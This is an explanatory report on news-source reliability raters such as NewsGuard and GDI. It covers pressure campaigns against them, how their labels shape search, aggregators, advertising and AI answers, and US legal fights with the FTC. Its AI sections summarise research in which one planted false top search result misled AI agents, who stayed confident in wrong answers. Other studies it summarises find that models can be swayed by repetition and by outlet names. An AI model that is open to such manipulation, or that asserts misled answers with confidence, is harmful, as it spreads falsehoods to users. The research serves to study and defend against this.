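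The dispute had consequences for GDI. Mediaite's *UK Government Pulls Plug On Funding For Global Disinformation Index* quotes a letter from the foreign secretary, David Cameron, saying that his department had not funded GDI since 2023 and had no current plans to do so. In November 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *The future of news*. UnHerd (2024) reported that it called for a review of such agencies and warned of "mission creep". Ross Clark writes in *The Spectator* that GDI has since stopped its risk assessments for advertisers, but Melford's January 2026 article still describes advertisers as using GDI's research.

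### Pressure on raters

Wikipedia's list of perennial sources attracts campaigns because one decision can affect citations across the encyclopedia. In February 2017 its editors decided that they should generally not cite the *Daily Mail*, which they accused of poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. The newspaper called the decision a politically motivated attempt by anonymous activists to stifle the free press.

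Outside groups and politicians also put pressure on Wikipedia over its source ratings. In June 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that monitors antisemitism, "generally unreliable" on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. More than 40 Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, to overturn the decision. The foundation replied that volunteer editors make such decisions, and the rating stood. In October 2025 the US senator Ted Cruz wrote to the foundation to complain of left-wing bias, including in how Wikipedia's list of rated sources treats conservative ones.

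The editors' defence is that they debate in public, weigh arguments rather than just count votes, and can reopen any decision. These practices make a secret campaign difficult, but they also reward people who have time to keep raising the same complaint. The three disputes are open disagreements about sources, and none shows that a malicious actor tricked Wikipedia into downgrading a sound outlet.

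Software can spread these decisions even though it took no part in them. Burdisso and colleagues took 553 of their labels from Wikipedia's list and classed sources with "no consensus" or an unfinished discussion as "mixed". A campaign against an outlet rated "generally reliable" would therefore not have to prove anything against it. The outlet would lose its starting value of +1 if the campaign kept the argument going until editors could no longer agree.

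A campaign can also mislead a rater with accurate evidence. Imagine two newspapers that each publish ten errors a year. Activists read every issue of one and report nine of its errors, while ordinary readers of the other report two. A rater who counts only reported errors will think the first newspaper is much worse. To avoid this, the rater would have to check a random sample of articles from each newspaper.

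Governments can also pressure raters. In December 2025 the United States barred Melford and four other Europeans from entering the country. According to PBS's *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of advancing foreign governments' censorship campaigns against Americans. Melford rejects this description of GDI's work.

A federal court suspended the underlying immigration policy on July 14, 2026, while a lawsuit against it continues. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) says the court found that the policy probably violates the First Amendment by targeting research and advocacy because of their viewpoint. The institute helped bring the case.

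Cutting a rater's funding is a decision about public spending, but a government that bars the rater's chief executive from entering the country gives other raters a personal reason to avoid offending it. Lawsuits and investigations, such as Consortium News's suit against NewsGuard and the FTC's demands for the company's documents, can also influence raters, regardless of legal merit. If raters respond by scoring outlets with powerful allies more leniently, other outlets will look worse by comparison.

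### What automation adds

People made the most contested decisions in these cases, and most of the abuses would be possible without software. But automation lets one decision affect many more outlets. Melford said in 2021 that people rated the larger sites for GDI, while software rated most of the others. GDI trained a separate classifier for each adversarial narrative, such as misogyny or climate change denial, and used it to search for matching content. An overly broad definition would affect thousands of small sites that no analyst had read.

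Labels can also keep circulating after a customer rejects them. Sayers reports that Oracle announced in 2023 that it was cutting ties with GDI over free speech, yet GDI's data still seemed to reach advertisers through Grapeshot in 2024.

Software can also make a disputed judgment look neutral. Burdisso and colleagues describe their algorithms as "robust to content-related biases" because the algorithms ignore what sites publish and in which language. This is narrowly true, since no political phrase in an article can directly change its publisher's score. But bias can still enter through the seed labels, and hostile links would lower a newspaper's score whatever it printed. The researchers warn against treating the scores as established fact. Readers who would question an anonymous group's list may be less suspicious of a number calculated from 909,354 connections.

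Publishers may also find it harder to complain about an automated label. NewsGuard's analysts contact a publisher before failing its site. Press Gazette understood that sites could appeal to GDI, but found that the process was unclear and that GDI did not appear to share its ratings with publishers. UnHerd did at least get an answer from a person. The local newspaper in the link example could not fix its label by correcting an article or changing a policy. Its editor would have to persuade the two hostile sites to remove their links or the developer to ignore them.

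Open software makes it easier for an outlet to challenge a wrong label. Burdisso and colleagues released their code and data, so an outsider could rerun the calculation without the two hostile sites and show that the label changes. The outlets on PropOrNot's list had no comparable way to prove their case. A small newspaper would still have to find out that it had been labeled and then find someone with the skill to run the test.

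## How labels change what people see

A reader who sees a low score can look up the reasons and read the story anyway. Software that uses the same score usually compares it with a cutoff and acts on the result. The label is then no longer advice, because nobody weighs it against other evidence and the reader may not know it exists.

Suppose exiled journalists run an accurate news site. They hide the names of the owner, editor and reporters for safety, mix news with opinion, and have published no corrections. Under NewsGuard's weights, the site scores 57.5. A reader who opened the full report could see that the site publishes nothing false and decide that the secrecy is reasonable. A program that drops every site below 60 would drop this one. If the reporters gave their names, the site would score 62.5 and the program would keep it, although its stories would be no more accurate.

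Labels can affect an outlet's visibility or income through four main channels:

| Channel | Who applies the label | What happens to a low-rated outlet | Who can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and social media | The platform's engineers | Its pages appear lower down | The outlet sees less traffic but not the cause; readers see nothing |
| News aggregators | Editors, or engineers who write selection software | Its stories stay out of the main feed | The outlet can check the feed but not the reason; readers don't see what is missing |
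| Advertising | Advertisers, agencies and their software suppliers | Its pages stay online but earn less | The outlet sees its income fall; readers see nothing |
| AI answers | Developers, through training or search filters | Answers leave it out or give it less weight | The outlet can test sample questions; readers see only the sources that the answer cites |

### Search and social media ranking

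Some platforms have described how they judge sources. Facebook said in January 2018 that it would survey users about which news outlets they trusted and use the answers to rank news in their feeds. After the 2020 US election, it gave more weight to an internal score of publisher quality, a change it described as temporary. Google publishes the guidelines that its human evaluators use to assess web pages, but says their ratings do not directly change any page's ranking. NewsGuard says that search engines use its data, which could mean displaying scores, ranking by them, or something in between.

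Outside researchers can't test a reliability score inside a commercial search engine, because the companies keep their ranking systems secret. In *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, Carragher, Williams and Carley therefore used simulations. They built a statistical model that predicts a news site's search traffic from its incoming links, outgoing links and number of pages. They then removed the links from 250 suspected link schemes and predicted the traffic again. For a second test, they calculated PageRank directly on a much larger map of the web.

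The table shows the average changes for sites with different reliability labels, which came mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC).

| Simulated change | Measure | Unreliable | Mixed | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore links from link schemes | Predicted traffic | −35% | −23% | −11% |
| Also give less weight to links repeated across a site | Predicted traffic | −32% | −20% | −5% |
| Ignore links from an extended list of link schemes | PageRank, whole map | −10% | −7% | −2% |
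| Demote sites with bad labels directly | PageRank, whole map | −38% | −34% | 0% |

The first three methods use labels only to find the link schemes, while the last uses them to penalise news sites. Each site normally starts with a small, equal share of PageRank. The researchers set this share to zero for sites with bad labels, which left those sites with only the PageRank they received through links from other sites.

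Direct demotion seems to be the most precise method, since the reliable sites lost nothing. But the researchers used the same labels to choose the sites and to judge the result. If MBFC had wrongly rated an honest newspaper unreliable, they would have counted its 38% loss as a success.

Promoting reliable sites had a larger side effect. When the researchers gave the starting shares only to sites with good labels, PageRank rose about 646-fold on average for those sites, but it also rose nearly fivefold for unreliable news sites. Total PageRank is fixed, so these gains came from the millions of sites that had no label.

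Ignoring link schemes also hurt sites that had done nothing wrong. About 1.3 million domains lost more than a fifth of their PageRank. The researchers examined about 7,000 of the more prominent domains that lost at least half. Of the 3,200 with a known category, 293 were news and media sites (including some local outlets that seemed reliable), 172 were law and government sites, and 89 belonged to universities. A narrower definition of a link scheme spared about a million domains from noticeable changes but halved the effect on unreliable news sites.

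These results are estimates of what a search engine could do. PageRank is one of many signals in modern search, and the researchers think search companies would not accept an 11% loss of traffic for reliable sites. They also point out that people who want unreliable news can switch to another search engine.

### News aggregators

An outlet can gain many readers by appearing near the top of a news app. Columbia Journalism Review cites a 2016 report that the number of visitors to Bloomberg's Apple News content rose 400% in a month, partly because it appeared regularly in the app's Top Stories section.

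Moon describes an October 2026 study in which the Media Research Center compared Apple's and Google's top stories with reliability ratings. The study included only outlets on Press Gazette's list of the 50 most popular US news websites. This restriction is a strength because it partly rules out the explanation that raters and aggregators both favour well-known outlets.

The Center had already found that few right-leaning outlets appear in these apps. In February 2026 its researchers recorded the top 20 stories on Apple News at about 8:30 each morning, 560 in all. NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* reports that only 2% of them, or about 11, came from right-leaning outlets. A later study, NewsBusters' *92 to 16*, reports that of the six right-leaning sites among the most-visited news websites, only one was among the 50 outlets that four large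 news apps promoted most, though with so few sites, one more would have doubled the share.

Newsroom size alone could produce the correlation the Center looked for. For example, 30 of the 50 outlets might have large newsrooms and 20 might have small ones. An aggregator that has never seen a reliability rating might feature 80% of the large outlets and 20% of the small ones, because large newsrooms break more stories. Raters might give high scores to 25 of the large outlets and 5 of the small ones, because large newsrooms are more likely to have a corrections policy and a staff page. On average, the aggregator would then feature 21 of the 30 highly rated outlets (70%) and 7 of the other 20 (35%), even though the ratings had no influence on its choices.

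Another plausible explanation is that Apple's editors value the same qualities as NewsGuard's journalists, or share their political assumptions. According to an audit in Columbia Journalism Review, a team of editors picks Apple's Top Stories, while an algorithm picks the Trending Stories. The Center's complaint about political balance could therefore be right even if nobody at Apple has looked at a rating.

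A better study would follow outlets whose ratings changed. If an aggregator featured a newspaper much less often soon after its score fell from 65 to 55, but featured similar newspapers with unchanged scores as often as before, the rating would be a likely cause. A contract or internal document showing that the aggregator used the scores would be stronger evidence. NewsGuard lists news aggregators among its customers, so the Center's suspicion is reasonable, but that doesn't show whether Apple or Google chose stories based on the scores.

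### Advertising lists

When someone opens a news page, the site often sells its advertising space in an automated auction that lasts a fraction of a second. Before bidding, each advertiser's software checks the site's address against an exclusion list of sites to avoid or an inclusion list of the only sites where it may bid. As more advertisers drop out, the space sells for less or not at all.

The type of list matters most to unrated outlets. An exclusion list lets a new local newspaper through because nobody has listed it, while an inclusion list blocks it for the same reason.

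Ratings can also bring money to news outlets. Many advertisers avoid news by blocking any page that contains words such as "Covid" or "shooting", which costs accurate newspapers income too. NewsGuard (2021) describes a test with the agency group IPG Mediabrands in which an advertiser used NewsGuard's ratings to add previously excluded news sites to the list of sites where its ads could run. NewsGuard reports that the campaign performed much better, but the report is marketing material for its own product.

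Other raters also supply advertisers. In a 2024 headline on its website, Ad Fontes Media announced a system for YouTube, built with the advertising company Pixability, that highlights reputable sources and screens out sensitive stories. Under such a system, a reliable outlet could still lose advertising on accurate reports about a war.

UnHerd's estimate of its lost advertising revenue is the clearest figure for a single outlet. It suggests that the loss can be very large even when the site looks the same to readers, but it doesn't show how much a low-rated outlet typically loses.

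### AI systems that choose sources

NewsGuard began seeking business from AI companies soon after ChatGPT appeared. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that in February 2023 NewsGuard announced it would license its ratings in a machine-readable format. It encouraged developers to use them in supervised learning, which trains a model on examples that people have labelled. NewsGuard now says that AI companies license only its data on foreign state-linked sources. If that is true, its scores for American outlets have had little direct effect on other companies' chatbots.

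A developer could use ratings to remove sites from a language model's training data, to reward the model during training for answers that rely on highly rated sources, or to filter search results before the model reads them. A mistaken rating is easier to fix in a search filter, because the developer only has to correct one entry in a list. If the rating has already influenced training, the developer may have to retrain the model.

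*NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that NewsGuard's own chatbot answers only from about 12,000 sources that the company's journalists have rated as generally reliable. The chatbot cites its sources and shares revenue with the publishers it uses. An outlet that NewsGuard has never rated therefore gets no citations or revenue from the chatbot, just like one that failed. Users who choose this product at least know that NewsGuard has selected the sources.

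There is a good case for giving AI users more information about sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. The chatbots cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper in 48.2% of the answers, but identified such a site as partisan in only one. NewsGuard sells labels that would identify these sites, so it has an interest in the result, though anyone can check who runs them.

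Chatbots also differ greatly in which reliable outlets they cite. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, tested four AI tools on news questions. ChatGPT used *The Guardian* in 58% of its answers, *The Telegraph* in 4% and the *Daily Mail* in none. ChatGPT never cited the BBC, which IPPR calls Britain's most trusted news outlet. Low reliability can't plausibly explain the BBC's absence, which IPPR blames partly on unclear rules about how AI companies may use journalism. *The Guardian* has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which may have helped it. An outlet's absence from AI answers is therefore weak evidence that someone has labelled it unreliable.

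### Source rankings that nobody published

An AI model can favour some sources even if its developer has never bought or written a list of source ratings. A language model learns by predicting text, and its training data contain many passages in which people quote official records as fact and treat anonymous posts with suspicion. To predict these passages well, the model has to learn which sources people tend to believe. This information is spread across billions of numerical settings, so an outlet can't look up its rank in a table.

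Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models in January using invented people, places and organisations, which the models could not have read about. Each model saw two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and had to choose an answer. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the probabilities moved:

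source preference = probability of answer A with the sources named − probability of answer A without them

If a model chose A 50% of the time at first, and 70% of the time once A was attributed to a newspaper and B to a social media user, its preference for the newspaper would be 20 percentage points.

Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations, which could disadvantage small outlets. The newspapers were fictional, so no rater could have supplied these rankings.

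Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points, even though the second copy added no evidence. A propaganda network that publishes one story on many sites might benefit from this. Telling the models to ignore repetition only partly solved the problem. Extra training worked better, cutting the effect by up to 79% in the one small model the team trained.

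Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably reveal how it ranks them. In 38 of the experiment's 195 cases, the model clearly favoured one source when asked directly but the other when it had to settle a conflict. The experiment used simple tables and multiple-choice questions, so the preferences may be weaker or stronger when a chatbot reads real articles.

Real news brands have a similar effect. In July, *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) reported an experiment on vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. Liao and Cao showed the models screenshots of six articles under the names of eight news outlets, asked whether each screenshot came from a credible, trustworthy news source, and measured the odds of "yes" against "no". When only the name changed, the main model's odds ranged from about 550 to 1 in favour of "yes" for *The New York Times* to almost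 100 to 1 against it for the *National Enquirer*.

The model's ranking correlated closely with MBFC's (0.88), but eight outlets are too few for a precise estimate. One important difference was that the model rated the *Daily Mail* as credible and placed it above the *Daily Mirror*, whereas MBFC rates the *Mail* low and the *Mirror* higher.

Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet's name affected the main model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. The poorly sourced version still counted as credible under a respected outlet's name, while the well-sourced version did not under a tabloid's name. The name outweighed the sourcing in five of the seven models tested.

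This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the question was about the source. A person who knows the *National Enquirer* would probably still distrust it after reading one careful article. But a fact-checking or moderation tool might use such an answer to judge the story itself. Someone could then make a false story look credible by copying a newspaper's masthead, or a moderator could miss accurate reporting from a tabloid.

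The researchers also found where the main model forms this judgment. When they copied its internal activity from one screenshot to another, the credibility answer began to change at the 19th of its 28 layers. Adjusting the activity there reduced the gap between respected and tabloid names by 41%, while a plain instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced it by 89%. The model could already recognise good sourcing, but by default it gave more weight to the outlet's name.

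### When the search results mislead an AI agent

AI systems that search the web also depend on the order of the results, so a search engine that ranks by reliability labels would influence which pages they read first. Propagandists and marketers already try to get their pages cited in AI answers.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, March 2026) measured how much the top search result matters to AI agents. The agents had 587 questions to answer and could search and read without limit across four invented collections of websites, which held 15,476 articles in total. In half the trials, the researchers placed one convincing false article at the top of the first search's results and left all the accurate articles available.

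GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and OpenAI's o3's fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The agents hardly searched more than before (GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page views, up from 6.5), and they remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, although the group was small.

The experiment suggests that ranking errors can cause errors in AI answers. If a bad label pushed the only accurate local newspaper below a site that repeats a rumour, an agent that relied too heavily on the top result would probably repeat the rumour too. However, the experiment did not include reliability labels, so it doesn't show whether they would have protected the agents.

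The models in this test are now old, and a newer test is more encouraging. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the false premise. According to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But Russia, China and Iran had already spread these stories, so chatbots may find published corrections of them, whereas Shah and Ozgur's agents had to work out for themselves which article was false.

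### One supplier for many services

An outlet dropped by one service can usually still reach people through others. This is less likely if the services all buy their ratings from the same company. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* offers one set of ratings to technology platforms, news aggregators, AI providers and advertising companies. Customers can connect their software to it directly, so a new score can reach many services without anyone at those services reading the report behind it.

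Suppose four services each exclude low-rated outlets, and the ratings each service uses wrongly give low ratings to 5% of 10,000 reliable outlets. The table compares the results when the services use four unrelated sets of ratings and when they all share one set.

| | Four unrelated sets | One shared set |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable outlets that at least one service excludes | 1,855 | 500 |
| Reliable outlets that all four exclude | Fewer than 1 | 500 |
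| Total wrongful exclusions | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The four services make the same number of mistakes whether their ratings are unrelated or shared. Unrelated ratings harm more outlets, but nearly all of those outlets keep most of their audience, while each of the fewer outlets harmed by shared ratings loses all four services at once. Real raters fall somewhere in between, because they often agree and sometimes copy from one another. Using several raters therefore gives less protection than the table suggests.

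A loss in one channel could also lead to losses in others. An outlet with less advertising income may publish fewer stories, and an outlet that people rarely find in search will probably attract fewer links. Software that rates sites by their links could then lower the outlet's score, even if the original label was a mistake.

UnHerd's dispute with the Global Disinformation Index is the closest documented example of the problem that arises when many customers rely on the same ratings supplier, but it involved only advertising. NewsGuard has customers in all four channels, so a single error in its ratings could spread across them. Its customer list doesn't show how often this happens, because each customer decides which ratings to buy and how much weight to give them.

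When several services get their ratings from the same supplier, mistakes can be easier to correct because an outlet has to win only one appeal. Services with a live connection to the ratings could then update within minutes, but downloaded copies would still contain the error.

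## US legal disputes over news ratings

Since 2023, several outlets have accused the federal government in US courts of helping news raters to harm them, while the rater NewsGuard has accused the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of punishing it for its opinions. The FTC has also obtained orders that limit how the country's largest advertising agencies may use ratings.

### The demand for NewsGuard's records

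In November 2024, before he became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, Andrew Ferguson wrote on X that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) had "led collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media, possibly in breach of antitrust law. On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, a legal order for documents that works like a subpoena.

The FTC's demand had 31 parts and went back to January 1, 2018, the year NewsGuard began. The FTC asked how the company decides its ratings, which lists it supplies, who its customers are and what it tells them, and also requested financial records. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the demand as seeking virtually every document in the company's history, including reporters' notes.

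NewsGuard gave the FTC 41,183 pages, and its lawyers met FTC staff at least ten times. In January 2026 the staff narrowed the demand, dropping the requests for financial records and individual subscribers' names but still asking which businesses use the ratings. On January 16 NewsGuard petitioned the FTC to cancel the whole demand, and on February 6 it sued the agency in Washington. The petition cited Ferguson's statements as evidence of bias, and Ferguson wrote the March order rejecting it.

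### The orders on advertising agencies

In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy its rival IPG, with conditions. A draft order barred the merged company from agreements that would direct advertising according to a publisher's "political or ideological viewpoints". Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, complained that this wording would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. NewsGuard agrees, saying it rates journalistic practice, not politics.

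The final order of September 26, 2025 removed that possibility by defining political viewpoints to include judgments about whether news reports are true and whether a publisher follows "journalistic standards or ethics". The FTC (2025) said it had changed the order in response to public comments. NewsGuard says the only comments supporting such a change came from Newsmax and groups it funds, but Ferguson also cites one from the British broadcaster GB News.

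On April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and settled with them. A sixth agency, Havas, agreed to a similar order after it was sued. *Nebraska Joins FTC and Coalition of States in Promoting Competition* (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, 2026) dates that lawsuit to June 30. According to the FTC, orders now cover all "Big Six" agencies.

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) binds WPP's media-buying business for ten years. WPP may not agree with other agencies to avoid a publisher because of its news or political commentary. It also may not rely on lists or ratings that distinguish publishers by their politics, the accuracy of their reporting, their commitment to diversity, or journalistic standards set by a third party. WPP may use such a list if an advertiser expressly tells it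 to.

Under the order, WPP can avoid every site that NewsGuard scores below 60 if an advertiser, such as a shoe company, asks it to. If the advertiser asks only for "suitable" sites, WPP cannot choose NewsGuard's list itself. It also cannot offer one client's list to another. WPP can still avoid "fraudulent content", but the order's definitions don't distinguish this from misinformation.

NewsGuard calls the Omnicom order a government blacklist. The FTC says the April orders have materially identical terms. If so, "blacklist" is too strong, because any advertiser can still ask for NewsGuard by name. But the default matters a great deal, because advertisers who rely on an agency's expertise are unlikely to know which rating to request.

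### The withdrawal and the appeal

The FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records on April 16, 2026, a day after it filed the April settlements. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC told the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind the demand. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made the harm worse, because more agencies now had to follow the terms it was challenging.

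The day after that reply, Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the FTC while the case continued. NewsGuard's lawyer told the Tracker that Friedrich had found no irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not repair. If so, she did not need to decide whether the FTC had retaliated. She left NewsGuard free to request an injunction again, but it appealed immediately.

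NewsGuard argued in a June 30 appeal brief that the FTC's investigation restricts its speech, partly by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). In October, the appeal judges asked the company's lawyer what kind of harm the investigation and merger settlement had caused, Law360 reported. That hearing is the latest reported step as of early December 2026.

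Withdrawing the demand does not by itself prevent the FTC from sending another. Media Matters, a left-leaning press watchdog, won more protection in a parallel case. It had reported in 2023 that advertisements on X appeared next to antisemitic posts, and it received an FTC demand in May 2025. A federal judge blocked that demand in August, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". In October the D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court also hearing NewsGuard's case, refused to suspend her order.

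Media Matters ended its lawsuit in May 2026. It announced that the FTC had agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The FTC had also dropped a demand to GDI on the day it dropped its demand to NewsGuard.

### The case for collusion

The FTC's case against the agencies runs as follows:

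1. Advertising agencies are competitors, and each should decide separately how to protect its clients' brands.
2. From 2018 the largest agencies worked through trade associations to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", a minimum standard that covered misinformation.
3. Raters such as NewsGuard and GDI helped put the standard into practice by identifying publishers to avoid.
4. The shared standard protected the agencies from competition and took income from publishers with disfavoured political views.
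5. Such an agreement between competitors is illegal, so a court may forbid it and restrict the lists that make it easy.

The disputed facts are mainly in the second and third premises. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the FTC's evidence includes a message that an official of the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an advertisers' group, sent to the agencies, quoting the line from the film *Fight Club* about not talking about Fight Club. The FTC presents this as a warning to keep their coordination secret. It may have been a joke, and even a wish for secrecy would not show what the agencies had agreed.

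Because of the settlements, no trial tested this evidence. Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reports that the three agencies neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. It adds that a court had dismissed a similar boycott case involving GARM a month earlier.

NewsGuard says it is not a legitimate antitrust target because it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools. If the figure is right, NewsGuard probably did not drive a boycott alone. But the advertising agencies could have colluded without it, and investigators often seek records from companies that are not the main suspects.

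### The case for retaliation

NewsGuard argues that the FTC is using antitrust law as a pretext:

1. Ratings of news outlets are journalistic opinions, and the First Amendment protects them even if they are biased.
2. Ferguson objects to NewsGuard's ratings because he thinks they disfavour conservatives.
3. The FTC imposed heavy costs on NewsGuard through its demand and drove away customers through the Omnicom order.
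4. Such treatment would deter an ordinary speaker from continuing.
5. The FTC would not have acted this way if it had liked the ratings.
6. The Constitution forbids officials to punish speech in this way, whether they act directly or through the speaker's customers.

In his order, Ferguson assumes for the sake of argument that at least some of NewsGuard's work is protected speech. He mainly disputes the fourth and fifth premises.

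On deterrence, he writes that every investigation costs money, that NewsGuard faced no fine, and that its petition described no change in what it publishes. Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* reports that NewsGuard's lawyer later gave Friedrich an example of such a change, saying the company had stopped publishing reports on misinformation in domestic advertisements and now covered only foreign misinformation.

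NewsGuard has given inconsistent figures for its legal expenses. In its complaint, the company put them at close to 30% of the revenue from its brand-safety services. At the hearing, its lawyer put them at more than 30% of *total* revenue, which would be a much larger sum because the company also sells subscriptions and data. The figure in the complaint is probably safer to use, since Ferguson quotes a similar one from the petition.

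NewsGuard also says that a long-time client that works with IPG and Omnicom declined to renew its contract, citing "recent developments that require us to take a more cautious approach". This fits NewsGuard's account, although the client did not name the FTC in the quoted passage.

On motive, Ferguson points out that the demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 outstanding, and that the other recipients had not published the same ratings. He also argues that NewsGuard cannot name a particular article or rating that provoked the FTC. Media Matters, by contrast, could point to its report about X. But a company that publishes ratings continuously could provoke an official through its work as a whole, so the lack of a single trigger is weak evidence against retaliation.

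NewsGuard relies heavily on Ferguson's public remarks. In an April 2025 interview, he described how regulators can investigate a company and cost it so much money that its easiest course is to "do what we say". He could have been describing either his own plan or a danger of regulation in general. *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the FTC accuses NewsGuard of mischaracterising his remarks.

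### What NRA v. Vullo means for NewsGuard

NewsGuard draws on *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 US Supreme Court decision, for its final premise. In 2018 Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also privately offered to be less interested in pursuing other violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups.

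The Court held that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use government power to coerce them to stop dealing with it. The Court decided only that the NRA had alleged enough for its claim to continue, not that the allegations were true.

NewsGuard's case clearly resembles *Vullo*. The FTC has power over NewsGuard's business partners and has publicly criticised the company, and some of those partners now have less freedom to use its services. Enforcing antitrust law would not automatically excuse the FTC. Some of the insurance programmes in *Vullo* did break New York law, and the Court said that this did not protect the regulator from a First Amendment claim.

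One important difference is that Vullo allegedly offered to overlook violations unrelated to the NRA's speech. The FTC says its orders address the conduct it was investigating, because the agencies' agreement worked through shared standards about misinformation. If the agencies did make such an agreement, some limit on how they use ratings would be a natural remedy.

### Facts that would decide the dispute

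The agencies may have colluded, and the FTC may also have wanted to punish NewsGuard. Evidence for one claim does not refute the other.

The most useful evidence on whether the agencies colluded would be their messages and contracts from 2018 onwards. The FTC's case would be strong if the agencies promised one another to apply the same standard, or complained when one of them departed from it. If each agency bought different lists because its own clients asked for them, the case would be weak, even if many of those lists named the same outlets.

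Internal FTC records could provide evidence on the retaliation claim by showing how staff chose the 17 recipients and what they planned to ask before Ferguson arrived. Comparing the demands would also help. Friedrich asked whether any of the others were as "incredibly broad" as those sent to NewsGuard and Media Matters. The FTC's lawyer said those two were similar in breadth, but declined to discuss several that are not public. Ferguson notes that GDI's demand had 29 parts. All three recipients study or report on misinformation, so comparing their demands reveals little about how the FTC treated recipients with no public record of rating or criticising media.

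The wording of the orders provides some evidence of the FTC's motive. A ban on agreements between agencies would address collusion directly, but the WPP order also stops WPP from choosing a reliability list on its own. Ferguson accepted in 2024 that NewsGuard is free to rate sites as it likes, yet the order restricts the ordinary sale of those ratings to an agency. Courts sometimes forbid lawful conduct to prevent an illegal agreement from re-forming, so the order's breadth doesn't prove a bad motive. But the FTC should have to explain why the narrower ban was not enough.

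An appeals court may resolve little of this dispute if it rules only on whether NewsGuard has shown irreparable harm. A related question is whether someone can challenge a demand for records before the government tries to enforce it. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports that Media Matters sees support for its position in a Supreme Court ruling for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre. A conservative group's legal victory can therefore help a left-leaning group, and NewsGuard may benefit from both groups' cases.

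### Suits over government support for raters

The left-wing site Consortium News sued NewsGuard and the United States in 2023, after NewsGuard gave it a low rating. It argued that NewsGuard's contract with the US military's Cyber Command made the company a partner of the government, so a low rating for a critic of American foreign policy amounted to official censorship. It also sued NewsGuard for defamation.

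A federal court in New York dismissed the suit over NewsGuard's ratings of Consortium News on March 26, 2025. According to NewsGuard, the court held that the ratings were protected editorial opinion and compared its rating system to a newspaper's editorial section. Defamation law normally requires a false statement of fact, and a judgment that a site is unreliable is hard to prove false.

The censorship claim faced a different obstacle because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Under long-standing Supreme Court precedent, a company does not become part of the government just by taking government money. Consortium News would have had a stronger claim with evidence that officials had asked for the low rating or helped write it.

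The Daily Wire and The Federalist, two conservative outlets, sued the State Department in December 2023, together with the state of Texas. They alleged that the department's Global Engagement Center, an office set up to counter foreign propaganda, had funded and promoted NewsGuard and GDI, whose ratings then caused the outlets to lose advertising. Because the suit challenged officials' own actions, the plaintiffs did not need to show that the raters had become part of the government. The department said the office worked on foreign disinformation and did not regulate American media.

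In May 2024 a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case and allowed the outlets to seek evidence from the department, without deciding whether their allegations were true. To prove the central claim, the outlets would have to connect the government's support to their losses, for example by showing that an advertiser began using GDI's list because officials had recommended it. A grant to test software abroad would be much weaker evidence. The Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024, after Congress let its authority lapse.

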